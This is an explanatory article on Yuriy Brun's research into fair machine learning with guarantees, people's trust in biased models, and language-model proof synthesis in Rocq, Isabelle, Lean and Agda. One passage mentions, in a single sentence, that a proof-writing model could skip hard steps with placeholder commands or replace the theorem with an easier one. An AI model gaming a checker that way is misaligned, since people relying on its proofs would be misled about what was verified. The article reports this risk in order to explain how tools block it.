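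Shifty's guarantee assumes that only the groups' sizes change. It may fail if the women who apply next year differ from those in the training data, or if the groups' shares fall outside the assumed range. Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the census data and the Brazilian student data, drawing new samples with different proportions. Existing methods, including earlier Seldonian algorithms, sometimes broke their fairness limits after the change, while Shifty did not. The researchers built the samples to meet Shifty's assumptions, so the experiments cannot show how often real populations meet them.

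*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) later compared Shifty with the paper's own method. Shifty made a standard fairness method fairer, but the paper's method was fairer still, with similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty had the exact make-up of the test data. Shifty chose among models already trained on the old data, while the paper's method trained a new one on adjusted data. The comparison measured accuracy and fairness, but not how reliably each method stays within a promised limit.

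A model's predictions can also affect people later. A loan decision, for example, may change someone's finances for years. *Beyond Prediction*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Weber, Metevier and colleagues, including Brun and Thomas, extends the guarantee to such effects. Its algorithm, THEIA, learns from records of what an earlier model predicted for each person and what happened to that person afterwards.

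THEIA has to estimate what would have happened under a new model. Suppose the old model had a 50 percent chance of making the prediction it made for someone, and the new model has an 80 percent chance of making the same prediction. THEIA multiplies that person's recorded outcome by 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5), then averages the weighted outcomes and runs a safety test as before. This works only if the old model sometimes made the predictions that the new one would make.

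Weber and colleagues tested THEIA on data about young people leaving US foster care and about 250,000 loan applicants. They accepted a 10 percent chance of breaking each limit, and across 500 trials every model THEIA returned stayed within the limits. In the foster-care test, it needed an eighth of the available data to return a model 90 percent of the time. With little data, its accuracy was about 90 percent, slightly below the other methods', but it caught up as the data grew.

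The other methods regularly broke the limits, but they were enforcing ordinary definitions of fairness and had no information about later effects. A more serious weakness is that the researchers simulated the later effects in the foster-care test, using a formula to control how strongly predictions influenced outcomes. THEIA did not have access to the formula. In the loan test, the effect of decisions on clients changed over time, and THEIA handled the change, but Weber and colleagues leave a general treatment of such changes to future work.

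### How people judge biased models

Brun has also studied whether people notice bias in a model and whether the bias affects their trust. On his homepage, he reports that bias affects men's and women's decisions about trust differently, and that the design of a chart changes how biased a model seems.

*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2024), which Brun wrote with Aimen Gaba, Cindy Xiong Bearfield and others, describes online experiments with more than 1,500 participants. The researchers varied how they presented models' accuracy and fairness and asked participants which models they would trust. Women trusted the fairer models more often than men did. Participants also gave fairness more weight when they read about it in text than when they saw it in a bar chart.

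In the 2026 paper *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Zhanna Kaufman, Brun and two co-authors compared five tools that explain a model's decisions visually. The participants were not machine learning experts. The better they understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because clearer explanations made the bias easier to see. Trust rose when the researchers made the model fairer, but it also rose when they made the display look less biased without changing the model.

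## Machine-checked proofs written with language models

### What a proof assistant checks

GenProg's bad patch for the median function passed every test because the tests covered only six inputs. Formal verification covers every possible input by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers usually write these proofs in a proof assistant that checks every step, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, Lean or Agda.

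Take a short lemma: n + 0 = n for every natural number n. Rocq's definition of addition has two rules, 0 + m = m and (k + 1) + m = (k + m) + 1. Both depend on the first number, so neither simplifies n + 0 while n is unknown. The proof needs induction:

1. If n is 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0.
2. Suppose the lemma holds for some number k, so that k + 0 = k. The second rule turns (k + 1) + 0 into (k + 0) + 1, which equals k + 1. The lemma therefore holds for k + 1 as well.

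In Rocq, an engineer writes this proof as a series of commands called tactics. The tactic "induction n" splits the goal into the two cases above, and further tactics deal with each case. Rocq shows the remaining goals after every tactic. When none are left, it checks the finished proof.

A language model can write the tactics instead, and it doesn't have to be reliable, because Rocq rejects wrong proofs. Even if 99 attempts out of 100 are wrong, Rocq will accept the correct one, and the wrong ones waste only computing time. This works only if the model has to prove the original theorem in full. Proof assistants have placeholder commands that let an engineer skip part of a proof and come back to it later, and a model could use them to skip the hard part. It could also replace the theorem with an easier one. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-writing system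 that blocks both.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it takes. One study of C compilers, which Brun's papers often cite, found bugs in every compiler it tested except in the verified parts of CompCert, whose developers used Rocq. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) say in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as its code, though elsewhere in the paper they give 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code. At either ratio, few companies can afford such proofs, and the paper describes the share of software that ships with them as "virtually nil".

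### Predicting one step at a time

Brun has worked on proof synthesis, the automatic writing of proofs, mainly with Emily First (his doctoral student until 2023) and Talia Ringer (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign). Their early tools searched for a proof one tactic at a time. A model trained on human proofs predicted several likely next tactics, and the proof assistant tried each one and discarded those that caused errors. The model then predicted the next tactics for each remaining partial proof. The search ended when a proof was complete or time ran out.

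ASTactic, an earlier tool by other researchers, based its suggestions only on the proof state, meaning the remaining goals and the facts available to prove them. TacTok, which First, Brun and Arjun Guha published in 2020, also used the tactics written so far. Brun and his co-authors compare this to how engineers work, looking at both their partial proof and the proof assistant's response. Passport, a 2023 tool by First, Ringer, Brun and others, also used the names of variables and lemmas, which often hint at their meaning.

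Models that use different information tend to prove different theorems. *Diversity-Driven Automated Formal Verification* (First and Brun, 2022) applied this idea in Diva, which combines 62 tools. A weak model can waste time but can't spoil the result, because Rocq accepts a correct proof whichever model wrote it. Diva and CoqHammer together proved 33.8 percent of the theorems in Diva's benchmark, which came from open-source Rocq projects. CoqHammer passes a goal and some known facts to automated solvers. It doesn't learn from proofs and can't do induction, but it contributed much of the total. In a later comparison on the same collection of projects, CoqHammer alone proved 26.6 percent of the theorems and Diva 19.2 percent.

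### Baldur: whole proofs and repairs

*Baldur*, a 2023 paper by First, Ringer, Brun and Markus Rabe of Google, presents a language model that reads a theorem and writes the entire proof instead of searching for it step by step.

The team started with Minerva, a model Google had already trained on mathematical text, in versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. They trained it further on theorems paired with human-written proofs from PISA, a collection of about 183,000 theorems from Isabelle's own library and a large public archive of Isabelle proofs. They used 95 percent of PISA for training and tested on 6,336 theorems. For each test theorem, Baldur wrote 16 or 64 candidate proofs, and the theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted any of them.

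One test theorem states that if f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), then applying f to the sum of a set of terms gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. The human-written proof treats finite and infinite sets separately and takes more than a dozen lines. Baldur found a two-line proof using an induction rule that covers both cases. Sledgehammer, Isabelle's equivalent of CoqHammer, can't prove the theorem by default because the proof needs induction.

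Another of Baldur's attempts at the same theorem failed. It started an induction without separating the two cases, and Isabelle reported that it could not work out which induction rule to use. Error messages like this are meant for people, but First and her colleagues trained a second model to use them:

1. They ran the first model once on every theorem in the training data.
2. They collected the proofs that Isabelle rejected, along with the error messages.
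3. They trained the repair model to take a theorem, a failed proof and its error message, and produce the correct human proof.

At test time, the repair model gets one try at each failed proof, and Isabelle checks the result. In a separate experiment, the team gave the first model some of the text before the theorem in its file, including earlier theorems and their proofs.

| Version of Baldur | Theorems proved, 16 attempts | Theorems proved, 64 attempts |
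|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, theorem only | 34.8% | 40.7% |
| The same, with repair | 36.3% | Not reported |
| 8 billion parameters, with preceding text | 40.9% | 47.5% |
| 62 billion parameters, with preceding text | 42.2% | 47.9% |

Repairing each of eight first attempts once raised the share of theorems proved by 1.5 percentage points over the same total number of attempts without repair. A repair model that didn't see the error messages did no better than writing more proofs. Giving Baldur the text preceding the theorem helped much more. The team looked at five theorems that Baldur could prove only with that text, and for three of them Baldur had copied and adapted a nearby proof.

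On the same benchmark, Sledgehammer alone proved 25.6 percent of the theorems, and an earlier language model with step-by-step search proved 39.0 percent. Baldur proved more than either, using about a sixth of the specialised computing time that the search needed. Thor, which combines a language model, search and Sledgehammer, proved more than Baldur, at 57.0 percent. Baldur's best-known figure, 65.7 percent, is the share of theorems that Baldur and Thor proved between them.

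The version of Baldur behind the 65.7 percent figure used the preceding text but no repair. In its announcement, however, UMass Amherst describes the repair loop and then credits "this process" with a remarkable increase in accuracy, citing that figure.

Minerva's original training data may also have included some of the test proofs, as the team acknowledges. PISA assigns theorems to training or testing at random, so Baldur may have trained on theorems from the same project as a test theorem. This makes PISA a fair test of how Baldur would perform for an engineer adding to an existing project, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on a new one. Diva's benchmark places each project entirely in training or testing. It also uses different theorems and a different proof language, so the difference between 33.8 and 65.7 percent doesn't measure progress from one tool to the next.

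### Four later systems

QEDCartographer, by Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues including Ringer and Brun (2024), returned to step-by-step search and added an estimate of how many steps remain. The paper illustrates the benefit with the lemma n + 0 = n. The tactic predictor assigns a 52 percent chance of being the right first step to "intros", which only introduces n, and 21 percent to "induction n". An older tool, Proverbot9001, follows the likelier branch and, in the example, runs out of time before returning to induction. QEDCartographer also tries "intros" first, because it estimates that 4 steps would remain, against 6 for induction. But every continuation it then considers has an estimate above 6, so it goes back to induction and finds the proof. It proved 21.4 percent of about 12,000 theorems, compared with 19.8 percent for Proverbot9001.

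*Rango* (Thompson, Fisher and colleagues, including First and Brun, 2024) presents a tool that searches elsewhere in the project for similar proofs. It repeats the search before every step, since the most useful example may change as the proof develops. To prove one lemma about CompCert's memory, Rango reused the opening of a proof from another file and later found a lemma that completed the proof. It proved 32.0 percent of a new benchmark of 10,396 theorems, and retrieving proofs raised the number it proved by 47 percent. Rango proved 29 percent more theorems than a tool called Tactician, the comparison emphasised in the abstract, but only 4 percent more than another tool, Graph2Tac.

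*Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reuses the working parts of failed proofs, since a proof that fails as a whole may still have split the problem in a useful way. Rocq normally stops at the first error, so it can't show whether later parts of a proof work. Cobblestone temporarily inserts placeholders to get past the errors, keeps the parts that work and has a language model or CoqHammer try to prove each remaining part separately. Using GPT-4, it proved 48 percent of a sample of theorems from open-source projects, and each attempt took 14.7 minutes and cost $1.25 on average. On a project published after GPT-4's training data ended, which the model could not have memorised, it proved 38 percent. Brun, Ringer and First are co-authors, and the paper lists First at Rutgers University, a more recent post than the one on Brun's page.

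*ProofCoop* (Kaufman, First and colleagues, 2026) builds on Diva's idea of combining models, but its models cooperate during the search, whereas Diva's worked separately. They can vote or bid on the next step, share lemmas they have proved and finish one another's partial proofs. Together with CoqHammer, ProofCoop proved 36.0 percent of its test theorems.

### Where the field stands in 2026

Several of the newest systems give much more control to a general-purpose language model, which works as an agent and decides when to look up a lemma, inspect the proof state or rewrite an earlier step. Tu, Zhao and colleagues built one such agent, AutoRocq, and tested it on C programs and parts of the Linux kernel (*Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, 2026). ProofCoder, from November 2026, gives the model still more freedom. It is not from Brun's group, although one of its authors, João Ferreira,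 also worked on Rango.

Afonso and colleagues tested ProofCoder on 200 difficult lemmas about C programs, some of which may be impossible to prove. Their comparison includes earlier published results for two of the tools Brun worked on:

| System | Lemmas proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ProofCoder, with GPT-6 Sol | 120 |
| AutoRocq, with GPT-6 Sol | 94 |
| AutoRocq, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86 |
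| Proverbot9001 | 56 |
| QEDCartographer | 46 |
| Rango | 40 |

ProofCoder cost about 8 cents per lemma. Part of its lead over the older tools comes from a much stronger language model, and AutoRocq also improved with a newer one. In the lower half of the table, QEDCartographer and Rango, both from Brun's group, lost to Proverbot9001 after beating it in their own papers, so an advantage on one set of theorems may not carry over to another.

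*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses step-by-step search, combined with small, specially trained models and Isabelle's own automation. The system proved up to 77.6 percent of test theorems from seL4, a verified operating system kernel. Experts who worked with it had to do 71.1 percent less proof writing on average.

Other researchers have built on the idea of breaking a proof into parts. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026) call Cobblestone the state of the art in proof repair in *Planning to Hammer*, but point out that it can split a problem only where an ordinary tactic splits it. Their system, Quarry, lets the model invent intermediate lemmas, and its success rate was 7 to 13 percentage points higher than the best rival's on each of three benchmarks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of only 8 billion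 parameters to do something similar in Lean. As reported in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, it proved 62.0 percent of 427 programs correct.

The highest scores are on self-contained problems. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Code wrote programs and proved them correct 98.1 percent of the time on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, after the researchers left out some of its problems. Large projects are a different test because proofs about real software depend on many definitions specific to each project, as Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriSoftBench*. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), researchers used OpenAI's Codex to update the proofs of a verified garbage collector. They set the goals and corrected Codex as it worked, and they compare the process to supervised maintenance.

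### The DARPA projects

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded much of Brun's work on proofs. According to Brun's CV, UMass Amherst's share of four projects comes to about $3.6 million:

| Project | Dates | Total budget | UMass share | Subject and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | Feb 2022 – Jul 2023 | $1.0 million | $504,032 | Better tactic prediction, with Ringer and Alex Sanchez-Stern |
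| EPSULLM | Feb 2024 – Nov 2025 | $1.0 million | $635,000 | Proof synthesis with large language models, with Ringer |
| VERSE | Mar 2024 – Sep 2027 | $21.8 million | $799,440 | Verification for working software engineers, with the firm Galois, Cambridge, Lockheed Martin and others |
| ASTRAL | Mar 2026 – Mar 2029 | $4.6 million | $1,664,176 | Mathematical proofs in Agda, with Emily Riehl and Ringer |

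With ASTRAL, Brun moves from software into pure mathematics. The name stands for Automated Synthetic Theorem-proving by Reasoning in Agda with Language models, and the project is part of expMath, a DARPA programme that aims to speed up mathematical research. Riehl is a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University. "Synthetic" mathematics starts from rules about the objects being studied, as Euclid did with points and lines, instead of building them from something else, such as coordinates.

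Agda users normally write a proof directly as a program, without the tactics that TacTok and QEDCartographer predict, so whole-proof methods like Baldur's may be easier to adapt to Agda. Limited training data is another difficulty. Brun and his co-authors say that Rocq benchmarks contain hundreds of thousands of theorems and that other proof languages have less data.

Much larger efforts have meanwhile used Lean. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a platform on which Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. ASTRAL therefore began just as language models were becoming able to formalise famous results. It can add evidence on whether they can do the same in a different language and style of mathematics.

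### Brun on AI and trustworthy software

Brun wrote a keynote paper in 2022 on the promise and perils of machine learning in software engineering. When UMass Amherst announced Baldur the following year, he said that language models often present wrong answers as if they were right, and that "often, the worst thing you can do is to fail silently." A proof assistant addresses this by reporting an error when a proof is wrong.

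The 2026 roadmap extends the idea to all programming. Brun and his co-authors worry that as AI writes more code, people will check less of it, and they cite research showing that programmers often accept incorrect generated code. They propose that AI should produce a formal specification of what the user wants, a program that meets it, and a proof that it does. They expect this to become possible within five to ten years.

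A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If the specification for finding the largest number in a list left out the rule that the answer must be in the list, a program that returned the largest number plus one would meet it, and a proof assistant would accept the proof without revealing the error. The same weakness let repair tools satisfy a test suite without fixing the bug.

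Brun and colleagues acknowledge that if a specification is wrong or incomplete, "the proof's value is limited". They propose developing the specification in conversation with the user. With one existing tool, TiCoder, the user answers questions about concrete cases, such as whether a function given the list 1, 3, 2 may return 3, 2, 1. A user can answer that without being able to read formal logic. If a later proof attempt finds a case where the program violates the specification, the user can decide which of the two is wrong.

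This makes mistakes easier to spot but can't rule them out, since nobody can ask about every case. The roadmap acknowledges that translating people's wishes into formal specifications still depends heavily on human checking, that asking too many questions would defeat the purpose of automation, and that the first results will probably be partial specifications. The CLEVER experiment shows that even grading a specification is hard. The researchers judged 98.8 percent of Claude's specifications "arguably valid", but the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3 percent, even after they excluded the incorrect parts of the benchmark.

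In an older criticism of verification, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by explaining, discussing and criticising it, and that a formal check cannot replace that human judgment. Brun and his co-authors agree that software engineering should remain a human process. In their plan, people decide what counts as correct, and a counterexample gives them something specific to argue about.
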